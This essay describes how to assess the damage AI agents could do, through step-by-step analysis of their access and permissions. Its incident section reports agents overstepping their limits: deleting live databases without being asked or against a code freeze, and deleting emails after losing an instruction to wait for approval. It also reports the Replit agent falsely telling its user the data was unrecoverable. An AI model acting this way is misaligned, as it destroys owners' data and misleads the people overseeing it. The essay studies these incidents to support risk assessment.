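The trouble began at about 14:14, when the alarm software froze at FirstEnergy, the company that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron in Ohio. The software's server failed at 14:41. Its programs moved automatically to a backup server, but the alarm program was still frozen, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the first server and believed they had fixed the problem, but they didn't check with the control room that the alarms worked. The operators didn't know the alarms were down, so they took the silence to mean that all was well. When neighbouring companies rang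 to report problems on FirstEnergy's lines, the operators trusted their own screens instead.

Power lines sag as they heat up. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's main lines touched trees that the company had let grow too tall, and each line shut off. The first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. Each time, the power shifted to other lines, which then heated up and sagged too. Smaller lines began to fail at 15:39.

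At 16:05:57 a fourth main line, known as Sammis-Star, cut out while carrying more than 120% of its rated load. Its relay, a device that disconnects a line when it detects a short circuit, had responded to the heavy current and low voltage as if they were a short circuit, though no tree had touched the line. The surge that followed triggered other relays in the same way, and they disconnected one working line after another. Protective systems also shut down generators, and by 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had stopped.

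The Task Force concluded that people cannot stop a cascade of this kind once it has started. Another report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, makes the slightly weaker claim that it is "difficult or impossible to stop with installed protection and controls", which leaves open whether better equipment could have stopped it.

The Task Force calculated that FirstEnergy could have averted the blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star failed. This cut would have been a little over a fifth of what the area was using. The blackout hit an area with 61,800 megawatts of demand, about 41 times the size of the cut. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for cutting demand this way, and its operators did not realize until very late that they had an emergency.

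The cascade ended partly because the surges weakened with distance and the denser, higher-voltage networks to the south and west could absorb them. The relays also helped by cutting every link between the north-east and the rest of the eastern grid, which left the failure no route to spread further. Within the isolated area, some pockets, including most of New England, balanced their own supply and demand and kept their power.

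The grid could absorb the loss of a main line at 15:05, but losing one at 16:05 was a disaster. An assessor who measures a setting on an ordinary day may therefore greatly underestimate the harm a single failure could cause. The useful estimate is for a bad day, when some equipment is already out of service and nobody knows.

### What made small faults so costly

In the terms of the injury model, the accidents divide up like this:

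| | Knight Capital | CrowdStrike | Blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stored hazard** | Power to trade the firm's money with no enforced limit | Critical services' dependence on machines running the same software | 50 million people's dependence on a connected grid |
| **Release** | Old code on one server | An update that called for a missing input | Lines touching trees, then the loss of Sammis-Star |
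| **Multiplier** | Endless repetition, and a repair that spread the fault | Delivery to millions of machines at once | Power shifting to other lines, and relays cutting off sound ones |
| **End** | Knight stopped sending orders | Withdrawal of the update, then repair of the machines | Separation from the rest of the eastern grid |

At Knight and CrowdStrike, the fault travelled through a single privileged route. Knight's router could send orders straight to the market, and CrowdStrike's updates went straight to a program with access to the Windows kernel. Both companies had checks earlier in the process, but neither had an effective one at the last step before the harm. The blackout fits this pattern less well because the grid had no single route like this.

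Having many identical recipients also increased the harm. A fault that would be a nuisance on one office computer stopped flights when it crashed 8.5 million similar computers. The grid's relays were not all identical, but many had settings that made them respond to a surge in the same way. Knight is the exception, since its losses came from one program repeating itself.

All three accidents unfolded faster than people could respond, though not always for the same reason. Most of the cascade's damage came in its last three minutes, too fast for anyone to stop it. Knight's staff had 45 minutes, plenty of time to switch off a machine, but they spent it trying to find out what was wrong while the router kept trading. The SEC wrote in its order that the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". A barrier that depends on a person has to allow time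 for that person to notice the problem, understand it and act.

Engineers and sociologists call a system tightly coupled when trouble in one part quickly affects the others and there is little slack to absorb it. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that tightly coupled systems whose parts interact in complicated ways will inevitably have accidents. Williams and Yampolskiy contrast his view with that of a rival school, which studies organisations that have run dangerous systems for long periods without a major accident. They also report an attempt to reconcile the two by noting that inevitability matters little in practice if the accident is likely to come long after the system is retired. This dispute is mostly about how often accidents happen, and both schools could agree on how much would be lost in an accident in a given system.

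The three accidents show that a very small fault can release an enormous loss, but they are poor evidence of how often small faults do so. They are famous because the losses were so large, and a fault that comes to nothing rarely gets a long official report. The earlier CrowdStrike updates, for example, had the same underlying mismatch and did no damage.

They do suggest ways to make the estimate. If loss builds up at a rate $r$ until somebody stops it after a time $t$, as at Knight, the total is roughly $r \times t$. For an agent that pays a company's invoices, the assessor needs to know how much it could pay out in an hour and how many hours might pass before anyone looked. If one action reaches $n$ similar recipients and causes each a loss of $c$, the total is roughly $n \times c$. This suits an agent that changes the settings on an organisation's laptops, although, as Microsoft's explanation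 implies, $c$ will be far higher for some recipients than for others.

Such a simple product doesn't work for the blackout, because the loss stayed small until the grid crossed a threshold and then jumped. The investigators needed detailed computer models to reconstruct even part of it. *The AI Safety Paradox*, a review by Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, describes critical infrastructure as highly interconnected and prone to failures that spread well beyond one site. The estimate for an agent connected to such infrastructure may have to be a wide range with an alarmingly high upper end.

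### Harm that builds up slowly

Some settings release harm so gradually that nobody could say when it began. In *Misalignment Harms Can Be Caused by Low Intelligence Systems*, a short essay on the forum LessWrong, DialecticEel (2022) argues that very simple software can do great harm in this way. The main example is the recommender, the program that chooses what a social media user sees next. Companies tune recommenders by testing different versions on different users and keeping whichever gets more clicks or profit, neither of which is the same as the users' wellbeing.

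DialecticEel writes the total effect of a company $C$ on a person $H$ as a sum over time:

$$\Delta H|_C = \int \left.\frac{\partial H}{\partial C}\right|_t dt$$

The term inside the integral is what DialecticEel calls the "interaction bandwidth", meaning roughly how strongly contact with the company is changing the person at time $t$. The size of the whole effect is then approximately the average intensity of contact multiplied by the total time $T$:

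$$|\Delta H|_C \approx \left\langle \frac{\partial H}{\partial C} \right\rangle \cdot T$$

Someone who spends half an hour a day on an app uses it for about 180 hours a year, so even a weak influence could add up. The formula is nearly true by definition, since any total is an average multiplied by a time. The influences must also push in a consistent direction for their effects to add up. If one post makes a user anxious and another calms them down, the two may partly cancel out.

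The argument is that time and intensity don't have to depend on a clever algorithm, because time depends on people's habits and intensity may depend mainly on the content. DialecticEel imagines an article so persuasive that everyone who reads it sells all their possessions and gives the money to a company called MegaCorp. To maximise MegaCorp's profits, a recommender would only have to show people the article. Such an article may not exist, but a platform that rewards engagement gives many people a reason to try to write something like it.

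A commenter called Dagon objected that this only moves the skill elsewhere, because finding or creating such an article would almost certainly take a complex model, and each susceptible reader might need a different article. Dagon objected similarly to the essay's comparison with clinical trials, which DialecticEel had described as simple statistics with large effects on health. Dagon argued that a trial comes at the end of a long process of discovery, and that most of the intelligence goes into the earlier stages.

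DialecticEel granted that making a drug is much harder than deciding which drug to give, but replied that the simple final decision often drives the outcome. If an article that worked on everyone did exist, a very basic program could find it by trying different articles and showing more of whichever did best.

Dagon seems right about where the skill is, but a weak agent may not need to have that skill itself. If thousands of capable people are already producing gripping material, their skill is part of the stored hazard, like the energy of a moving car. The objection is stronger if persuasion has to be tailored to each person, because a simple recommender could not do the tailoring and the average intensity would stay low. DialecticEel accepts that an intelligent system that tracked each user could have stronger effects, and claims only that severe harm doesn't require one. The essay makes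 the mechanism plausible, but it includes no measurements of harm and so doesn't establish how large the effect is.

Slow harm can match a sudden accident in size. A company losing $1,000 a minute to a fault would take about 320 days to lose as much as Knight lost in 45 minutes. That leaves far more time to step in, but only if somebody is measuring the loss. Coldicutt and colleagues warn that a decline in workers' mental health, for example, may take much longer to appear than the short-term safety gains from an AI system, and may be harder to measure. An assessor therefore has to factor into the estimate how long a small, steady harm could continue before anyone noticed.

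## Step two: listing what the agent can reach and is allowed to do

Once an assessor knows roughly how much a setting could lose, they work out how much of that loss the agent could cause. They do this by listing the actions within the agent's reach, the set called $R$ earlier. A hospital agent that can only read the canteen menu can cause little of the hospital's possible loss, whatever its aims.

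### Apollo Research's framework

In November 2025 the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published a framework for making this kind of list. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wrote it to help governments and companies avoid losing control of AI systems, and they considered outcomes as bad as human extinction. Ideally, they would have started from an AI's capabilities (what it can do at its best) and its propensities (what it tends to do in real use), but they concluded that researchers don't yet understand either well enough for officials to act on that knowledge.

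Researchers disagree about which capabilities an AI would need to escape control and what those capabilities consist of. They also have no common threshold for when a capability becomes dangerous. Anthropic set one of its thresholds at fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, while a Google DeepMind threshold in the same area depends on how much AI has already sped up AI development. Two abilities might also be dangerous only in combination, and separate thresholds would miss that danger.

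The framework therefore looks at the deployment context, affordances and permissions that people choose when they put an AI to work. The deployment context is the AI's job and where it does it. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army and one that helps select the army's targets both work in a military environment, but a fault in the targeting system is far more likely to kill someone. Affordances are what the AI can reach, and permissions are what it is allowed to do. An AI may need both to complete a task. To post on a social media site, for example, it must be able to open the site and have permission to post there.

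This approach suits weak agents because it doesn't rely on the assumption that an agent with little skill can do little harm. Skill does matter in one checklist question, which is about what behaviour an affordance would unlock "given the AI system capabilities". For a first list, it is probably safer to ignore that condition and write down everything the tools make possible, since the company may soon give the same tools to a better model.

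### The questions applied to customer email

Suppose an online furniture shop wants an agent to answer its customers' email. Stix and colleagues work through a similar case, an assistant that manages one person's inbox, and most of their reasoning applies here too.

The first question on the checklist is whether the deployment context is high-stakes, meaning that a malfunction could do severe harm and could spread before anyone had time to respond, as in critical infrastructure, the military, or AI research itself. A furniture shop doesn't qualify. Another question on the checklist is whether any particular affordance or permission would make the context high-stakes. In the shop's case, access to every customer's address and payment details would at least raise the stakes.

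The shop should then ask what else could fail as a result. If the warehouse software dispatches goods whenever an order's status changes to "approved", an agent that can edit the status can give away furniture. Stix and colleagues tell assessors to assume that the AI is misaligned or malfunctions and work through the plausible failures, so the shop doesn't have to guess how likely either is. If the remaining risks outweigh the benefits, the shop should not deploy the agent.

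For each affordance and permission, the assessor asks whether the job needs it, what else it would allow, and whether a narrower version would do. The shop's answers might look like this:

| What the shop might grant | Does the job need it? | What else it allows | Narrower version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the inbox | Yes | Passing one customer's details to another | Only the current conversation |
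| Sending email | Yes | Writing to every customer at once | Replies only, or staff approval of each message |
| Company files | A few of them | Attaching a confidential contract to an email | One folder that only staff can add to |
| Downloading attachments | Sometimes, for photos of damage | Bringing in malware | Image files below a certain size |
| Deleting email | No | Destroying the record of a complaint | Archiving |
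| Internet access | No | Much of what a person can do online | None |
| Order records | Yes | Copying or changing other people's orders | The order in question, read-only |
| Issuing refunds | Debatable | Giving away money repeatedly | A daily limit |

The rows on order records and refunds are additions for the shop. In the original example, Stix and colleagues drop internet access because the user can supply the information the assistant needs, and deletion because archiving tidies an inbox just as well.

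The narrower versions can greatly reduce the possible loss. If the shop has 40,000 customers, an agent that can write to anyone could send all of them the same damaging message, while an agent that can only reply reaches one customer per incoming email. A refund limit of £200 a day would keep the loss from refunds to about £1,400 if staff check the refunds weekly and software enforces the limit. No software enforced such a limit at Knight Capital.

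Permissions also affect how much of the agent's activity people see. If staff approve each message, they read what the agent writes, but an agent with permission to send freely may write for weeks without anyone checking its messages. Stix and colleagues ask assessors to weigh this loss of oversight against whatever the extra permission gains.

They also ask whether the AI could manipulate people into giving it more access. Their concern is mainly with future, highly capable systems, but a weak agent may get more access just by asking. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) cites studies in which phone users routinely granted apps excessive permissions out of habit, poor understanding or too much trust in familiar apps. The shop should decide in advance whether the agent may request more access at all, and who would approve or refuse its requests.

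Finally, the list goes out of date. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise at regular intervals and whenever the risk changes, for example if the shop switches to a more capable model or starts receiving more confidential email.

### The International AI Safety Report's version

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make a very similar division in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They describe a deployment environment by its criticality, meaning the importance of the systems the AI interacts with, and by the AI's access and permissions. "Access" here means much the same as Apollo's "affordances". The agreement isn't independent confirmation, because Charlotte Stix was also in the report's writing group.

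Bengio and colleagues differ mainly in keeping capabilities and propensities in the analysis. On their account, people lose control of an AI only if it can undermine their control, tends to use that ability, and works in an environment that gives it the opportunity. The abilities they list include deceiving people, evading oversight and making copies of itself, so a weak agent would probably not meet the first condition. This is reassuring about the extreme scenarios they have in mind, but an agent needs none of those abilities to wipe a company's database.

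Bengio and colleagues illustrate why an AI's environment matters by comparing an AI that has access to cloud computing, and so might create new computing resources for itself, with a customer-service chatbot that has no such access. The comparison is fair for a chatbot that only chats. But if the furniture shop gave its email agent a browser logged in to the company's cloud account, the agent would have that access while still doing customer service, so its job title would be a poor guide to what it could do.

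### The tools that agents have

The best public evidence on what agents can reach in general is Stein's March 2026 study of tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. It covers tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common open standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery, then used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove anything that wasn't a real server. This cut 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers, which offered 177,436 tools.

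The same model sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools, such as a search for concert tickets, read data. Reasoning tools analyse information, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by sending cryptocurrency. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

Only 36% of the published tools were action tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. Stein attributes the rise mainly to tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. About 58% of all the servers included at least one action tool, so someone who installs a server only to let an agent read something may easily give it a way to change something too.

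Stein identifies five developments that widen what agents can do:

- Agents get tools for acting as well as for perceiving.
- Their tools work in open environments, such as the whole web, instead of through one narrow connection.
- The tools serve higher-stakes work.
- Use spreads across more kinds of work and more countries.
- AI agents help to write the tools. The share of new servers with detectable AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

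For one agent in one company, the questions about action, openness and stakes matter most. The spread of tools across countries matters more to a regulator worried about many agents failing together. AI help in writing tools becomes a problem for an inventory if the agent can write and install its own, because the list is then never final.

Stein scored the stakes of each tool by matching it to an occupation in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database. O\*NET surveys ask workers "What results do your decisions usually have" on other people, or on their employer's reputation or money, and turn the answers into a score from 0 to 100. Stein counts scores below 50 as low-stakes and those above 75 as high-stakes. Most action tools fell in between, in occupations such as computer systems administration. The main exception was finance, which is high-stakes but had far more tools than the general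 pattern would predict. Other high-stakes servers handled tax filing, medication management and drone navigation, though tools in high-stakes occupations usually did the less serious parts of the job, such as processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions.

This score is useful for tracking a whole market but would mislead someone assessing one agent. The survey covers the usual results of workers' decisions, whereas an assessor needs to know the worst possible result. Most of a systems administrator's decisions are probably routine, but one of them could delete every record the company has.

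Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use, because someone can install a server without an agent ever calling its tools. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. The figures leave out cached copies, remotely hosted servers and ready-made connections in chatbots, but count repeat installations when a developer sets up the same server on several new machines. There were only about 80,000 downloads in January 2025, compared with 14 million in February 2026, so a few popular servers could have shaped the early percentages. Stein suggests that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. The shift towards action is large enough that it is probably real, but the 65% figure doesn't measure how much of agents' activity consists of actions.

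What an agent can do also depends on how the company configures it. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of deployers typically allowed an agent no more than ten steps before a person intervened. That limit restricts long plans more than single harmful actions.

### Why written permissions can understate real access

A company usually has some record of what its agent may do, in a settings file or a policy. Let $W$ be the set of actions on that record. If the agent can do everything in $W$ and other things besides, then

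$$\max\{L(a) : a \in W,\; s(a) \le k\} \;\le\; \max\{L(a) : a \in R,\; s(a) \le k\}$$

and an assessor who works from the record alone may underestimate the worst loss, perhaps by a great deal.

One cause is broad credentials. A password or access token often gives access to much more than its holder needs, because issuing a general one takes less work. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a software vendor's analysis that found cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study that found excessive permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are scripts that automate jobs such as testing code. These figures describe accounts and scripts in general, so they suggest what an agent might inherit when a company gives it existing credentials, not what agents typically have.

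Excess permissions have persisted partly because the people who hold them rarely use them. An accountant with access to the engineering files may never open them. Agents may be less restrained. The same paper reports a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more power than the task needed in over 30% of cases. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a finding that models choose such tools more often after a temporary failure. In one of its own test tasks, the agent has to update one employee's manager, and the available tools include one that edits all the company's directories at once with master credentials. An agent could pick that tool without being hostile or clever.

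General-purpose tools are another cause. A browser gives the agent access to every account it is logged in to, as in the earlier Google Drive example, and a command line can run any program that the agent's account can run. Stein found that servers that could take actions made up 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers. Narrow tools are easier to control. For example, the coding agent Claude Code lets users allow or block specific tools in advance, but relies on them to review the use of riskier general tools case by case, which becomes tiring as that use grows.

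Finer control is possible, but *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that it is still uncommon. Its example is IronClaw, an agent system that governs its tools with four coarse permissions.

An agent can also gain access through other software. Many agents use "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools that somebody else has published. *SkillScope* (2026) reports that 7,033 of 16,743 user tasks in its tests, or 42%, led to actions beyond what the task needed. These actions came mainly from the skills' written instructions, so a list of tools alone would have missed much of the excess. *"Allow" to Achieve* reports that agents operating phones also widened their own access by granting unnecessary permissions in ordinary pop-ups, with no attacker involved, though the models varied a lot.

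People can extend an agent's reach too. If the furniture shop's warehouse staff send out a replacement sofa whenever the agent requests one by email, the agent can ship sofas, even if its written permissions mention only email.

An assessor can find much of this hidden access by listing the agent's tools and credentials and writing down what each one gives access to, including people who act on the agent's requests. The assessor then does the same for every system on the new list, and repeats this until a round adds nothing. For the shop, the inbox connects to the order system, which connects to the warehouse. It also helps to log in to a test copy with the agent's credentials and see what works, because the settings may differ from the documentation. Sometimes this test shows that the agent has less access than recorded, for instance because an old permission refers to a system that no longer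 exists.

### Payments, industry and water

Payments are where agents have most clearly gained new access. Stein counted 47 servers with payment tools in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. That is a 34-fold increase, but the total number of published tools grew about 36-fold over the same period.

Established financial companies have since begun opening their services to agents too. *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* (Pizzolato, 2026) reports that by June, Visa had partnered with OpenAI to allow transactions by agents, Mastercard was promoting a framework for machine payments, and Coinbase and Robinhood were opening their platforms to agents. In September, *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Ant International had introduced a business account from which agents can move money under set permissions. These announcements don't show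 how much money agents actually move.

A written limit is hard to enforce if the organisation handling the payment can't see the limit. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. If someone tells an agent to spend up to £50 on shoes and it spends £500, the bank may see only an ordinary purchase. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority plans rules that would cover agents' identity and delegated authority, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

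There is much less evidence on industrial control and public infrastructure. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026), who runs the industrial security company Dragos, warns that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are improving security monitoring. The warning is about AI in general, so it gives little idea of how many agents can control machinery.

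Water companies appear to be starting to use agents. Water Online's *Agentic AI Takes The Next Step In Addressing The Water Sector's Challenges* describes a software layer that controls an AI model's access to a utility's operational systems. In Water Online's *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations*, the vendor Xylem Vue describes agents that coordinate with business systems while people validate critical decisions. Neither article shows that agents run pumps or treatment plants by themselves. But a utility that connects an agent to its operational systems through such a layer should include those systems in the inventory, because somebody may later change the layer's settings.

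### What narrow access costs

Cutting an agent's access can make it less useful. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents are valuable because they can carry out tasks flexibly, which tempts developers to give them many tools and broad credentials from the start. It recommends judging any restriction by how often it blocks legitimate work and how much trouble it causes users, as well as by the attacks it prevents.

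Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to widen agents' access as AI improves, and they doubt that society will always want the limits they propose. Bengio and colleagues similarly say that restrictions in critical environments may mean giving up real benefits.

Some restrictions reduce the agent's usefulness much more than others. The furniture shop loses almost nothing by archiving email instead of deleting it. It loses more by showing the agent only the current conversation, because a customer who complained last week will have to explain everything again. If staff have to approve every reply, the agent may save too little time to be worth having. It makes sense to begin with restrictions that remove a large possible loss and leave the agent nearly as useful, and a surprising number of those in the table seem to do so.

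Permissions that change with the task may also ease the conflict. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that companies gave employees one set of permissions per role because nobody could issue new ones for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out which permissions it needs, and the paper's tests suggest this is feasible. How well such least-privilege schemes work as barriers is a separate question. They can't help much when the task itself requires dangerous access, as when a company asks an agent to clean up its live database.

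An assessor should therefore be suspicious of an inventory that looks safe because the agent can do hardly anything. If the shop's staff find the agent useless unless it can issue refunds and see order history, they will probably grant it both within a few months, so the inventory should include the access the agent is likely to end up with.

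## Step three: recognising single actions that cause large losses

Most actions on an inventory like the furniture shop's could do little damage even at the worst moment. The assessor must then find the few that could each cause a large loss on their own. These matter most with a weak agent, because it can usually carry out a single action but may well fail at a 20-step plan.

Incidents with real agents suggest four warning signs: nobody can undo the action, it takes effect immediately, it affects much more than the task involves, and nothing outside the agent has to confirm it. Archiving an email has none of these, while deleting a company's live database can have all four.

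### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Reports date the deletion to 24 or 25 April 2026. The 24th seems right, because Crane posted on Saturday 25 April and said the deletion happened on Friday afternoon.

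The agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a version of the system used for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch (a wrong login detail). It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.

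To do that it needed a token, which works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web addresses, and says he did not know it could also delete stored data. The agent used it to send Railway a single request. Railway's system deleted the volume, which held both the live customer data and Railway's backups, without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

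The newest backup PocketOS could use at that point was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental desks to collect their cars, and the staff had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of his newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

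Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours, as does the OECD. That figure may be inexact, because Crane wrote his post more than 30 hours after the deletion, and by then his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

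The newer data was not lost for good, though for two days nobody at PocketOS knew that. The deletion had made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company also keeps copies at another site in case of a disaster such as a data-centre failure.

Part of this account comes from the agent's own explanation, which Crane asked for. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model asked to explain itself will write something plausible, which may not describe what produced the action. Crane could confirm that the quoted rules were consistent with Cursor's documentation and his project's settings, but not that the agent had guessed.

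### How the four marks combined

Until that week, Railway kept data for 48 hours after a customer deleted a volume on its website, but erased it immediately if the instruction came from a program. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have given him far more time than he needed. An inventory that only noted "can delete volumes" would have missed the difference between the two routes, which made the deletion a crisis rather than a nuisance. Railway has since applied the delay to both.

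Crane quotes the chief executive as replying that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". It had already happened to another customer 11 days earlier, so the hazard existed before the PocketOS agent sent its request. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, that customer asks for help recovering a volume, and a Railway employee answers that deletion by this route is immediate and permanent.

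The action could affect so much because the token had such broad access, and Crane and Railway disagree about whose fault that was. Crane says every Railway token can do everything. Abdelwahab replies that Crane's token had the widest access available and that narrower ones existed, but the sign-up process didn't make it obvious which to choose. Both may be partly right, because most of the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited to a workspace, project or environment, not to a type of operation. A token for managing the live site's web addresses might therefore still have been able to delete the site's data.

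Cursor's instructions told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing", much like Knight Capital's unconnected $2 million limit. An assessor should treat an action as unconfirmed unless something outside the agent can stop it, and should also check how people have set the agent up. One reader of the Tom's Hardware article remarked that many users now let their agents confirm everything automatically.

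Reversibility is often a matter of degree. The damage from a deletion depends mainly on how old the newest surviving copy is and how long it takes to restore. At PocketOS, the newest copy seemed to be three months old until Railway recovered the rest of the data.

The deletion took very little skill, since it was one request in a format that Railway documents for its customers. The agent needed somewhat more skill to find a token and recognise it first. But even if the whole sequence had four steps, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete it about 81% of the time.

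Avoiding the deletion would have taken more skill than carrying it out. A careful engineer would have checked what the volume contained, or asked Crane. A weaker agent is probably less likely to make that check. But it might also have given up at the credential mismatch instead of looking for a token, so it isn't clear whether PocketOS would have been safer with a weaker agent.

The furniture shop can apply the same marks to its own inventory. A message to all 40,000 customers has all of them if the agent can send it without approval. A mistaken refund may be hard to get back, but it reaches only one customer. Changing an order's status to "approved" is easy to misjudge, because anyone can change the word back, but the warehouse may already have put the sofa on a lorry. The assessor has to ask whether the shop can undo the effect, which may be much harder than changing the status back.

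### Replit and the deleted inbox

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Lemkin had told the agent not to go ahead without human approval. He had also put the project under a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes, but it evidently didn't block the agent's commands.

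The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it. Lemkin said afterwards that he should have challenged the agent's statement. Someone with less experience might have believed it and given up. An agent's false report can therefore make a reversible loss permanent, and producing one takes no skill. Deleting the data also took little skill, because removing records is among the first things anyone learns to do with a database.

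Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was introducing automatic separation between test and live databases. With that separation, an equally careless command would have destroyed only test data.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, wrote on X that an agent had deleted emails from her inbox. She was using OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model carry out tasks on the user's computer. Yue had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, and this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to summarise their conversation, and by her account the summary left out the instruction to wait. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer.

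Deleting an email is very easy. The agent failed to keep following an instruction, and this problem may well be worse in weaker models, which tend to do less well on long tasks. Yue's job was to make AI systems do what people intend, so ordinary users seem unlikely to have the expertise to avoid this kind of accident.

### Wrong advice at Meta

An agent can also cause a loss without taking the harmful action itself. In March 2026 The Information reported one such incident at Meta. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a second employee used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without the second employee's permission. The first employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and exposed a large amount of company and user data to unauthorised engineers for about two hours. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data.

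The agent only wrote and posted a wrong answer. The employee who acted on it supplied the access and the technical ability. As with the furniture shop's warehouse staff, a list of software permissions would not have shown this route.

This case fits the four marks less well than the deletions do. Posting an answer is harmless by itself, and the employee could have checked the advice before using it. In effect, the employee had to confirm the action, and did so without realising what it would do. The agent's skill may matter more here than in the other cases, since an engineer would be less likely to follow advice that looked incompetent. But an agent that is weak by the standards of late 2026 can still write a fluent technical answer, and the people who need to ask may find its errors hard to spot.

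### Incidents from the second half of 2026

Stronger models still cause these accidents. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for a test one, according to the Russian-language report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). Backups saved only part of the data.

In September a developer asked Claude Code to copy some files, correct the copies and leave the originals alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) reports that the agent had completed ten recovery tasks for this developer without trouble. In the eleventh, the test area contained 614 folders that were pointers to the original files. When the agent cleared out the test area, it followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files. About 7,300 of them should have been deleted, but the other 48,218 were the developer's working files.

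TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* gives the deletion time as 103 seconds, or nearly 470 working files a second. The deletion also damaged the developer's archive of earlier versions, which still listed thousands of file names but had lost their contents. The account comes from the developer's own Reddit post, which is no longer available, so outsiders can't easily confirm the details.

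Clearing out a test folder is routine, but noticing that the folder is really a pointer takes more knowledge than deleting it. Neither the ten successful tasks nor CrowdStrike's earlier updates gave any warning of the failures that followed. An agent's good record is evidence that an action is safe only if the earlier tasks could have gone wrong in the same way.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a year of lecture notes on constitutional law and his whole current syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported in November that he had recovered the files through Dropbox. The agent's mistake was about as bad as the others, but Baude lost little because a copy survived.

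The finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, was also deleted that autumn, a few weeks before its premiere on 22 November, but the cause is disputed. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the newspaper Aftonbladet's sources blamed an AI agent that the production company had let into its server. The broadcaster's programme director said that no AI agent had acted independently and blamed human error.

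The director also said that the real problem was a backup that hadn't worked. The raw footage survives, so the producers can edit the season again, but the premiere has moved to next year. Who pressed delete matters little when assessing the hazard, because one deletion could wipe out about a year of the producers' work even if they had never used AI.

### What the incidents leave open

Crane stresses that PocketOS was using the best model it could buy, and Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, describes the agent as one of the best on the market. The incidents are therefore direct evidence about strong agents. For deletions, they seem to apply to weak agents too, because the harmful step was so easy. But companies may give weak agents less access, and therefore fewer chances to do damage.

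No investigation has shown that any of these agents had bad aims. The agent at PocketOS seems to have been trying to fix a login problem. The incidents therefore don't show how often an agent with bad aims would choose such an action.

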